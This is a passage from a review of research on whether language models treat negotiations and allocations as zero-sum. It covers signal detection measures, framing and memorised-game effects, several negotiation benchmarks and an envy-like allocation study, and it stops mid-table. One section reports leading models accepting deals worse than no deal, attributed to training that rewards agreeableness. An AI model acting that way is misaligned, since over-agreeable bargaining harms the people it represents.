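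*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) treats fear of exploitation and limited capacity to process information as separate reasons why people miss joint gains. In its experiment, a language model confidentially interviewed both negotiators after they reached a deal, then proposed a better one, which both usually accepted. Confidentiality should reduce the fear, but the model also searched for improvements that the negotiators hadn't thought of, so the result can't show which obstacle mattered more. Comparing this model with a mediator that kept the interviews confidential but made no proposals would help separate the two.

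### A worked example with 200 situations

A model could be bad at telling zero-sum situations from positive-sum ones, or it could tell them apart fairly well but lean towards calling them zero-sum. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for analysing judgements, separates these two faults.

The following numbers are invented as an illustration. Two models each label 100 zero-sum and 100 positive-sum situations.

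| | Zero-sum situations called zero-sum | Positive-sum situations called zero-sum | Correct | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 40 | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |

The theory assumes that each situation provides some evidence of being zero-sum, and that the model answers "zero-sum" when this evidence passes a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve for zero-sum situations and another for the rest. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means that the model answers "zero-sum" too readily.

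Let H be the share of zero-sum situations that a model calls zero-sum, and F the share of positive-sum situations that it calls zero-sum. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it, so that z(0.5) is 0. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

For Model 1, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.4) is −0.25, which gives d′ ≈ 1.53 and c ≈ −0.51. For Model 2, z(0.7) is 0.524 and z(0.3) is −0.524, which gives d′ ≈ 1.05 and c = 0.

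Model 1 is more accurate than Model 2, but only Model 1 is biased toward zero-sum answers. In 40 of its 50 mistakes, it treats the total as fixed when both sides could gain. Model 2 makes 60 mistakes, 30 in each direction. If Model 1 kept its sensitivity and moved its threshold to the midpoint, it would be right about 78% of the time.

Which model is more accurate also depends on the mix of situations. If 90% of them were positive-sum, Model 1 would be right 63% of the time and Model 2 would still be right 70% of the time. Model 2 is more accurate when more than two thirds of the situations are positive-sum, which is probably true of most people's dealings with colleagues and shops. A test with no zero-sum situations would be worse still, because Model 1 would look the same as a model that answered "zero-sum" at random 40% of the time.

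Real models can also have similar accuracy but opposite tendencies. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined models' decisions about whether to use a software tool in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5 Mini scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a measure of accuracy, but Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

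An apparent threshold may also reflect only a tendency to answer with one word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using an object was a wise choice, then reversed the question, for example by asking whether it was a mistake. In four models, the apparent reluctance to act was mainly a tendency to answer "No". The other twelve remained reluctant after the researchers allowed for this. A test of zero-sum judgements could likewise ask both "Must one side lose?" and "Can both sides gain?" about the same situations.

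The simple formulas assume that both bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this with three models on factual questions. Equal widths should give a slope of 1, but the slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84. With unequal widths, d′ depends partly on the threshold, so a comparison between models with different thresholds, like the two above, is only approximate. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a check in which models judged whether people or AI had written a text, while the researchers changed the order of the answers and the stated share of AI texts. Both changes should move the threshold without changing sensitivity. Researchers could run the same check on zero-sum beliefs by telling a model that 20%, 50% or 80% of the situations are zero-sum.

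An instruction to win may also act mostly on a model's threshold for calling a situation zero-sum. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found, as its title indicates, that a model's standing instructions affect its decisions to refuse unsafe requests in this way. If zero-sum judgements work similarly, an instruction to win would make the model call more situations zero-sum, whether or not they are, without making it worse at telling the two kinds apart.

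### Does one hidden belief predict many answers?

A model may label a situation correctly and then act as if the label were wrong. If it makes sense to say that a model has a belief, that belief should help predict its answers to quite different questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden number can help predict answers across such different questions.

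The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each model answered 16 separate questions about every case. Three were about how likely the fact was, with answers given as a number, a range or a verbal rating. The other 13 were about decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

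Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one prompt, the model had to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. In another, it could take a bet that would gain 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. A third counted missing a sick patient as four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A model that maximized its average result would use the same threshold in all three, because 1/(4 + 1) is 20%.

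Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has a hidden degree of belief, q, between 0 and 1. If P is the chance that the model says yes to a particular decision,

log[P/(1 − P)] = α + β log[q/(1 − q)], with β greater than 0.

α and β can differ between decisions, but q must be the same for all of them, and a higher q must make a yes more likely on each one. The researchers estimated α and β on some cases. On new cases, they estimated q from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated q from the 13 decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

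For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all their other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

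To apply this to zero-sum beliefs, researchers could write several hundred situations with known payoffs, some of which allow a deal that is better for both sides than an even split. They could ask the model how likely such a deal is, whether to propose a trade, whether to pay a small fee to learn the other side's priorities, and whether to accept a bet that the deal exists. If a single probability, q, predicted all the answers, researchers could fairly call it the model's belief about that situation. A model with a zero-sum belief would have too low a q across many positive-sum situations. A model with a competitive aim could have a high q, because it recognises that both sides could gain, but it would need a much higher q than usual before it proposed the trade. Distrust would have the same effect, so researchers would still need the scripted partner to distinguish it from a competitive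 aim.

So far the method has covered only yes-or-no facts and single decisions, whereas a negotiation lasts many turns. A model's belief can also change as it reasons. When Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities the models gave came from differences in the reasoning they had produced. The researchers claim only that we can predict a model's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, which is enough for a zero-sum test. They accept that a sceptic could agree and still deny that models believe anything.

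### The same payoffs in different words

Framing experiments change a prompt's wording while keeping the payoffs the same, to measure the wording's effect. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 always cooperated when the prompt described the players as friends sharing something, whatever the game.

Rewording a test can greatly change models' choices. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two versions of an imaginary vote between A and B. One version said that anyone who chose A would survive and anyone who chose B would die if fewer than half chose B. The other said that those who chose B would die if more than half chose A, and that everyone would survive if more than half chose B. The rules are the same except in an exact tie. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and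 68.8% with the second. Mistral models went from 0% to 100%, while DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%.

Wang and Zhang call B the cooperative choice, but it creates no joint gain, because everyone also survives if everyone chooses A. Choosing B helps only by protecting others who chose it. The experiment therefore shows how strongly wording affects models, but it does not show that the first version made them see the vote as zero-sum.

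Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, wrote 1,535 stories about risks such as an arms race, each built on one of six simple games. These included the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In chicken, each side wants the other to back down, but both suffer most if neither does. The researchers tested models on the stories with and without numerical payoffs. In these two games, when the numbers were added, the models made the choices that were best for both sides together 10.6 percentage points less often. They reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only their own choice, 7.7 points more often. With no story, the models defected in the prisoner's dilemma, which is its equilibrium choice, about 91% of the time. The numbers hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

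The stories also included 28 control cases in which the same choice was best for each player and for both together. Every model made that choice in at least 96% of cases, and almost all made it every time. Even models that often defected in the prisoner's dilemma rarely defected when they had nothing to gain from it. The control cases were few and easy, but the results count against the idea that these models treat every encounter as a contest.

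Some changes of wording matter less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund, as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about 94% of what it had in both versions. The paper concludes that the story didn't significantly alter the main behaviours, but for o1-mini the share of free riders fell from 69% to 46%, a sizable change.

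### When a model has seen the game before

Models have read many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, including the standard answer. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B gave perfect answers to famous textbook games. On newly generated zero-sum games without names, it came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two choices per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. A researcher who used only the famous games would have mistaken memory for skill. The answer format can cause the opposite mistake, making a model seem less skilled than it is. A larger Qwen model did even worse on most of the new games, but only 8% of its answers were in the required format, so its low scores may not reflect a lack of skill.

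Recognizing the game can also change how cooperative a model looks. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) disguised the prisoner's dilemma step by step. They had copies of each model play 50 rounds against each other and recorded how often the first player cooperated.

| What the prompt contained | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
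|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game's name and its equilibrium | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No mention of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, and rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Circle" and "Square" instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the options were labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect". On six new dilemmas with neutral labels, their cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 39%. The small Llama model had defected mainly when the prompt named the game. These are older open models, but testers should still expect that a famous game can make a model look more cooperative or more competitive than it would if it were responding only to the payoffs.

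Models' choices can still be biased when the labels are neutral. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) used the labels A and B in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. They found that the order of the options affected what models chose, and they suspected that some apparent cooperation came from attention to the largest payoff.

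*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, because they adapt to new opponents, play in distinct styles and give explanations that fit what those opponents do. The adaptation is good evidence against pure recall. The explanations are weaker evidence, since a model can give a plausible reason for a move it made on other grounds. A model could also use both recall and reasoning, by recognising the game and then reasoning about the particular opponent.

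Bare payoff tables hide a game's name, but Cobben and colleagues found that models defected most in that format. A fairer test would put newly generated payoffs into an ordinary story, such as two nurses swapping shifts, and give the choices neutral names. It would also include a matching story in which the total payoff is fixed.

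## Do models miss joint gains when they negotiate?

Many language models miss joint gains when they negotiate over several issues. Some miss more than trained people do, although the strongest models miss less. Their deals can look just like those of people who assume a fixed pie. But in the experiments that tracked the bargaining most closely, models often correctly identified the other side's priorities and still failed to use them to reach a good deal.

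### The first tests

Davidson and colleagues, who used the pizza example to separate opposed, shared and tradeable interests, had copies of the same model negotiate with each other for up to ten rounds. Six models passed a qualifying test, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each side could score between 0 and 1, and both scored 0 if they failed to agree. On a single issue, the two sides could average at most 0.5 if their interests were opposed, but both could score 1 if they wanted the same thing.

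When copies of GPT-4 reached agreement on an issue where both sides wanted the same result, they averaged 0.99. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.78 and Claude 2 averaged 0.61, which is not much better than splitting the difference. Trading across issues was harder for every model. In the two-issue games where the sides had opposed interests but different priorities, the averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, so the models gained almost nothing over an even split.

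A negotiator who assumes that interests are opposed on every issue should miss shared interests as well as trades. GPT-4 rarely missed a shared interest once it reached a deal, which suggests that its problem was working out trades rather than a general belief in conflict. The evidence is weak, though. Thompson and Hastie found that the two errors were unrelated in people. GPT-4 also reached a deal in only 58% of the shared-interest games and about 5% of the trading games, and it may have assumed a conflict in the games that ended without one. Developers have long since replaced all six models.

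### Thirteen models and 23 pairs of students

PieArena, a newer and harder test by Zhu and colleagues at Yale, scores each deal in two ways. The total pie, P, is the joint gain defined earlier, and a side's pie share is the fraction of P it receives.

Efficiency is P divided by the largest total that the scenario allows, so its maximum is 1. A model can take the whole pie and still miss some of the possible gain. In the earlier two-issue example, where the largest total is 16, a deal that gives A everything has a pie share of 100% for A but an efficiency of 10/16, or 0.625, so more than a third of the possible gain is lost. The trade has a pie share of 50% for A and an efficiency of 1.

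To measure efficiency, Zhu and colleagues used a job negotiation in which the recruiter and the candidate disagree about some terms and want the same thing on others. Each of 13 models negotiated with a copy of itself 20 times, exchanging messages for up to six rounds each time. For comparison, 23 pairs of business students negotiated the same job at the end of a negotiation course and averaged 0.874 of the maximum.

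The table gives the models' average efficiency, first on their own and then with a scaffold, a set of extra prompts that helps a model track the negotiation and plan. The averages cover only runs that ended in a deal Zhu and colleagues could verify. The last column shows how often a model correctly calculated the value of a multi-issue deal in separate games between different models, without the scaffold.

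| Model | Alone | With scaffold | Verified deals out of 20 (alone, scaffold) | Correct calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 19, 19 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 | 20, 18 | 94.6% |
| Grok 4 | 0.943 | 0.941 | 18, 18 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 19, 18 | 100% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.902 | 0.938 | 16, 15 | 80.6% |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 19, 15 | 15.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | 0.934 | 18, 18 | 80.0% |
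| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.822 | 0.860 | 19, 17 | 80.0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 | 0.891 | 16, 16 | 44.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 | 18, 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 19, 20 | 83.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.780 | 0.860 | 19, 20 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 20, 12 | 12.0% |

On their own, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the five models ranked below it did significantly worse, and the other four didn't clearly differ from the students. The students are a demanding comparison, since most people have never taken a negotiation course.

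An efficiency of 0.80 is a modest result, because any deal that both sides prefer to walking away creates some joint gain. In the two-issue example, even a simple half-and-half split scores 0.625. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were clustered tightly around 0.80, and occasional blunders would have spread them out more, so the model seems to have bargained in a way that consistently lost about a fifth of the gain.

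Poor arithmetic probably explains part of the loss. Across the 13 models, efficiency without the scaffold correlates with the share of correct calculations at about 0.58. But o4-mini calculated correctly 96% of the time and scored only 0.780, while Grok 3 scored 0.854 despite getting most of its calculations wrong. A negotiator can find a good trade by knowing roughly which terms matter most to each side, without adding up the points.

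These results also make language models as a group look better than they are. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and screened them, partly by whether they could reach a valid deal in this same scenario six times out of six. Most of the models they dropped would presumably have done worse. On the other hand, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all released newer models since, so a low score for Claude Opus 4.5 is a poor guide to how Anthropic's current models perform.

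### Belief or skill?

With the scaffold, no model did significantly worse than the students, and five did significantly better. The scaffold could have corrected a false belief or made up for a lack of skill, depending on what the extra prompts contain.

Before each message, the model privately completes two steps. First, it records the offers so far and rates how much the other side seems to care about each issue (high, medium or low), noting whether the other side said so or the model is guessing. Then it plans its next message, with instructions to look for exchanges in which it gives up issues worth little to itself and a lot to the other side. The scaffold therefore supplies the idea of trading across issues, which a negotiator with the fixed-pie assumption lacks.

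Zhu and colleagues also tested the first step alone, writing down the other side's priorities, on 12 of the models. If the main obstacle were a false belief about what the other side wants, this step should produce most of the improvement. It significantly helped three models, whereas the two steps together helped six. One way to measure the size of the effect is to compare random pairs of deals, one made with the extra prompts and one without, and subtract the share of pairs in which the deal without the prompts was better from the share in which the deal with them was better.

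| Model | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +10 points | +71 points |
| Grok 3 | +22 points | +78 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +88 points | +77 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +54 points | +17 points |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 3 gained little from recording the other side's priorities but a great deal from also planning a trade, so their problem looks more like one of skill or habit than of belief. Grok 4.1 Fast got all of its gain from recording priorities, which we would expect if the model had guessed those priorities wrong and this step corrected it. But the step also records earlier offers, so it could have helped simply because the model had lost track of them.

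The first step also doesn't rule out that the models it didn't help held a false belief. Each model fills in the ratings itself, so a model that assumed opposed interests could write down its own priorities as the other side's. The scaffold does show that most of these models could reach better deals without further training, but didn't do so unless prompted.

The improvement is also less uniform than it appears from the averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average over verified deals rose from 0.754 to 0.860, but the number of those deals fell from 20 to 12. In the worst case, where the other eight runs created no joint gain, its average over all 20 runs fell to 0.516. The true figure may be higher, because in some of those eight runs the two sides may have agreed and then reported the terms incorrectly. The gains for Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and ERNIE 4.5 are more certain, since none of them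 lost any deals. "Not significantly worse" is also a weak standard, because with so few deals the data are consistent with Gemini 2.5 Flash still being about 0.08 below the students.

### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) examined where in a negotiation joint gains are lost. Two copies of the open model Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, interior and warranty. The researchers drew new private values for each side in every negotiation. In some negotiations, they also gave one or both sides a list of the other's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. They ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement.

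The model wrote out its reasoning before each message, and the researchers used another model to extract what it believed about its partner. They counted a belief as correct if it was about one of the partner's five most important terms and had the partner's preferred direction right, for example that the seller wanted a later delivery. By the middle of the talks, buyers with the list were right more than 70% of the time, while buyers without it did worse but still better than chance.

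Before making any offer, one informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and an annual service plan, but cared little about the trade-in value or the down payment. The buyer concluded that it could push for better terms on those last two. If it had assumed a fixed pie, it would have expected the seller to resist most on the issues the buyer valued most.

Accurate beliefs didn't reliably help the side that held them. Each side's score below ranges from 0 for the worst deal allowed to 1 for its ideal deal.

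| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 |

When only the seller knew what the other side wanted, the buyer gained and the seller lost. Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything in return. Where the two sides preferred different options for the car's model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, within $1,000 on average. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

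The sellers missed joint gains because they didn't link what they gave to what they wanted in return. A simple fixed-pie assumption explains this poorly, because these models judged the other side's priorities fairly accurately. A negotiator who makes that assumption should also see each concession as a loss and resist it, but the sellers gave things away.

The fixed-pie assumption may still explain some of the loss. Cosentino and colleagues also measured how far each deal was from the nearest efficient one, meaning a deal that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. In a second experiment, giving both sides the list cut the average distance by more than a third, from 0.084 to 0.053. When they repeated the study with DeepSeek-R1, the distance fell by about a third, from 0.109 to 0.074. So part of the loss came from not knowing the other side's priorities. The models may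 have assumed that those priorities mirrored their own, or they may just not have found out what they were.

Some of the loss remained when both sides had the list, but the list was only a rough ranking. In Erdogan and colleagues' trading experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 agents created much more joint gain when they knew the exact values than when they knew only which resource the other side preferred. Some of what looks like bad strategy in the car negotiations could likewise result from too little detailed information.

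Three features of the study make the models look worse than they may be. Both sides were told in their prompts that making a deal was important and that any deal worth more than walking away was better than no deal, which encourages giving way. The measure of whether a concession was worthwhile compares only changes within the same message, so it would miss a favour that the partner returned in the next one. Finally, the conclusion in the title is about whether a side used its knowledge for its own advantage. The information did increase joint gains, and the combined score was highest when both sides had it.

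Cosentino and colleagues then tried to teach the missing step with a template. Before every offer, the model had to name something to give, something to ask for and a package that combined them. Its prompts already included an instruction to trade flexible items for critical ones, so the template mainly added the requirement to put each trade into words. This did not bring deals closer to efficiency. In one example, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller countered by offering accessories in return for cutting the allowance to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but both sides wanted a concession on the trade-in allowance.

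The share of informed negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20% with the template, which Cosentino and colleagues count against the template. That difference may be chance, because when they ran their basic arrangement twice, with no list and no template, the share was 13% in one run and 5% in the other.

This failure can't be compared directly with the success of the planning prompts in PieArena, because the two studies used different models and scenarios. Record-keeping may still matter, though. The PieArena scaffold keeps a running record of the other side's best offer and what that side seems to value, and bases each plan on that record. The template asks for a new trade every turn, with nothing to make each trade build on earlier ones.

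Negotiation researchers measure the fixed-pie assumption in people by asking them to fill in the other side's payoffs before the talks begin. None of these experiments does this with models. Davidson and colleagues came close by asking each model, before every offer, what the other side would accept, then comparing the offer with the answer. GPT-4's offers matched its estimates 92% of the time. Google's chat-bison matched its own 61% of the time, and otherwise offered more than it thought the other side needed. This was an early sign of the same gap between knowing something and using it, but it doesn't show whether the estimates were right. A 2024 benchmark called NegotiationToM did test how well models understand a negotiating partner. According to *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, models were worse than people at tracking the partner's beliefs and intentions.

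### When only the price is open

Haggling over a single price, as in the bicycle example, provides the control that a test of zero-sum beliefs needs, because the two sides can lose the joint gain only by failing to agree.

GPT-5 bargained hard when the total was fixed. Zhu and colleagues had it play the buyer of a small property against business students, and it took 60.3% of the pie on average across 68 balanced sessions. In a job negotiation with several issues, GPT-5 with the scaffold took 46.2% against students who had just received extra coaching, but this share could easily differ from an even split by chance. The same model had reached 96% of the possible joint gain when it negotiated a job with a copy of itself. So GPT-5 can compete over a fixed total and still find joint gains when the total can grow, which would be hard if it generally believed that negotiations are zero-sum.

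Without the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 took only 44.7% of the pie against other models in the price negotiation, but 58.9% in the games with several issues. So a model can evidently lose a fifth of the joint gain when negotiating with a copy of itself even if it doesn't haggle especially hard over price.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger price-only tournament, with 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. This is probably the study covered on December 5 in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), since the university and the numbers match.

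The most successful of the five models took the largest share and also closed the most deals, although a hard bargainer might be expected to lose more of them. When selling, it opened far above its cost and then came down in measured steps. This can get a high price from buyers who are willing to pay it and still reach a price that others will accept. A cautious model that conceded quickly had both the smallest share and the fewest deals when it was buying. Five models are too few to prove that one style causes better results, but the pattern is a reason not to treat an aggressive opening offer as a sign of lost joint gains.

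Other models open aggressively without the measured steps. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that people adapted smoothly to the situation and the other side, whereas the models anchored at the extremes of the range where a deal was possible, regardless of how strong their position was. A model could have a fixed habit like this without holding any belief about the other side's interests.

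### Agreeing when there is nothing to gain

Bergemann and colleagues note that leading models sometimes accept deals that are worse for them than no deal, and fail to walk away when the buyer's maximum is below the seller's minimum. They attribute this to training that rewards agreeableness. A strong zero-sum assumption should lead to the opposite mistake, with models concluding too quickly that no deal can benefit both sides.

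Zhu and colleagues screened out models with the same failing. In their test, the buyer will buy a site only if free to use it however they like, and the seller will sell only if the current use continues, so no price can satisfy both. Of the 232 models that worked reliably enough to test, 149 walked away all six times. The other 83, more than a third, failed to walk away at least once.

Many of these 83 models are weak, and a model that misses an incompatible condition may be careless rather than optimistic. A model could also agree too readily and still overlook trades. But a bias toward reaching agreement would explain a lot of what happens in the multi-issue games, because a negotiator with that bias will accept the first tolerable package, which is seldom the best one.

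### Trading coloured chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that compared language models with people and with purpose-built software in the same game. Each of three players received ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 per chip.

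Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If the first player trades a blue chip for a green one, the first player gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40. Changing the number of green chips changes how they divide the $0.70, but not the total. A player who assumed that everyone valued the chips alike would think that no swap could make the group better off.

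Players in groups of three took turns making a total of nine offers, and the other two players could accept or refuse each one. The researchers recruited 216 people, who kept their gains as real money, and replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each group was made up entirely of people or of one kind of agent. The researchers compared each group's total gain with the most it could have achieved without leaving anyone worse off.

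The third kind of player was a Bayesian agent, a program that assigns probabilities to how much the other players might value their chips and updates these after each acceptance or refusal. It proposes the trade with the highest expected profit for itself. Groups of these agents achieved 74% to 80% of the maximum, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour version, the language models reached up to 62% and people reached 59%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than GPT-4o.

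The program's only objective was its own profit, and the other players often refused its offers, yet its groups created the most value. GPT-4o made cautious offers that left a lot for the other players, who usually accepted them. People's offers looked fairer, but the other players refused them more often. GPT-4o therefore missed joint gains while making generous offers, which is hard to reconcile with a competitive aim. The program had the advantage of an explicit method for learning what the others valued and calculating which trade to try next.

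Not all of the shortfall is a mistake. Economists proved decades ago that when players' values are private, no bargaining procedure can both guarantee the maximum joint gain and give everyone a reason to be honest, so even excellent players would lose something. Both language models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them. However, Qian and colleagues also tried two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, and neither could reliably propose trades that the rules allowed.

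### Why did warmer agents do better?

The researchers wrote the prompts in these experiments. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT instead held a public competition, which drew entrants from more than 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan. Each entrant wrote a prompt for a negotiating agent, and the agents then negotiated with one another across several scenarios. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports the results of more than 180,000 negotiations.

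Warmer agents did better on all the main performance measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. One agent, called "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it. When talks break down, both sides lose the entire joint gain, so an agent told to win at all costs can do badly even when judged only on winning.

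The warmth result may be due more to information than to kindness. In another account of the research, the MIT negotiation scholar Jared Curhan describes warmth as being friendly and sympathetic, but also showing an understanding of the other party's needs. Asking about those needs corrects the fixed-pie assumption in people. An agent that asks also gives the other agent less reason to hide its priorities or leave. The competition can't separate these effects, and entrants who chose a warm style may have written better instructions in other ways.

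These results also don't show how a model negotiates by default, because each agent followed a person's instructions. If "The Art of the Deal" treated every negotiation as a battle, that assumption came from its author. Instructions are one way for human assumptions to affect a model's behaviour, but they are separate from what the model absorbed in training.

### A model between two people

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* describes an experiment in which people lost value by bargaining almost entirely over price. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain by text chat, and a model interviewed both sides in confidence after they had made a deal. The pairs could include any terms they liked and were told that they weren't competing with each other for the bonus. Yet of the 83 pairs who negotiated without a model's help, only eight wrote anything in the space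 for other terms.

The model, GPT-4.1, then worked with 75 other pairs after they had agreed on a deal. It left the price unchanged for 73 pairs and added other terms for all 75, mostly about when the payment was due and who would handle the transfer. Both sides accepted the new version in 65 pairs. People who went through this process rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't.

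The order of events helps explain why people were willing to talk. Before the two sides agree on a price, a buyer who urgently needs the domain has to hide the deadline, or the seller will ask for more. Once the price is settled and can't change unless both sides agree to a new deal, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale. People can therefore have a good reason to leave joint gains unclaimed, even if they suspect the gains exist.

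GPT-4.1 is also one of the models that scored below the students in PieArena, at 0.805. When it acted as a go-between, it had no stake in the outcome and could ask both sides what they wanted, whereas a negotiator has to guess the other side's priorities while pursuing its own. A settled belief that one side's gain is the other's loss would probably have hurt its performance in both roles. Its success as a go-between therefore suggests that the negotiator's role explains some of the joint gains it missed.

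The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies measured different things. PieArena calculates what each deal is worth, while the domain study asked people how satisfied they were. A clause about who pays the transfer fee may please both sides without being worth much to either, and some of the extra satisfaction may have come from being interviewed. A direct test would have the same model act as both go-between and negotiator in one scenario with known payoffs, and score its proposals and deals on the same scale.

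## Do models give up points to stay ahead when they divide resources?

A model can miss a good deal in a negotiation because it lacks information or plans badly, so the outcome is weak evidence of its preferences. Allocation tasks mostly avoid this problem because the model sees every payoff and picks one division. If that division gives it fewer points than it could have had, it may be pursuing an aim other than maximizing its own points. Suppose a model has to choose one of these options for itself and a peer.

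| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 1 | +3 | 5 |
| C | 2 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −6 | +5 | −7 |

A model that wants the most points for itself picks A, while one that wants the largest lead picks D, even though it loses a point. Suppose a model values its own points plus w times its lead. Option A is then worth 5 − 2w and B is worth 4 + 3w, so the model prefers B to A if w is above 0.2. It prefers C to B only if w is above 2, and D to C only if w is above 3. A model therefore needs only a slight interest in its lead to choose B, but an extreme one to choose D.

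Some choices don't reveal which preference produced them. A gives the chooser the most points, the highest total and the smallest gap, so a model that favored any of the three would pick it. Choosing B could reflect a preference for being ahead or only an aversion to being behind. A model with no preference for leading would still pick B if it counted being one point behind as worse than losing half a point.

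Even so, these options reveal more than the dictator game, in which one player divides a fixed sum with another. In that game, each dollar the player keeps increases both their payoff and their lead. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) notes that standard dictator games can't separate altruism from social comparison because they are constant-sum.

### Eight models and three payoff tables

The four options come from *neuralFOMO*, a study of envy-like behaviour in eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small 3.2. Each conversation had three turns. The model first chose an option. The researchers then told it that it was ahead or behind by a small or large margin, and let it switch. Finally, they told it what its peer had chosen and let it switch again. The peer was presented as another of the eight models, but the researchers assigned its moves. They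 ran 896 conversations with each of three payoff tables.

The table below gives the points for the model and its peer, followed by the model's lead.

| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
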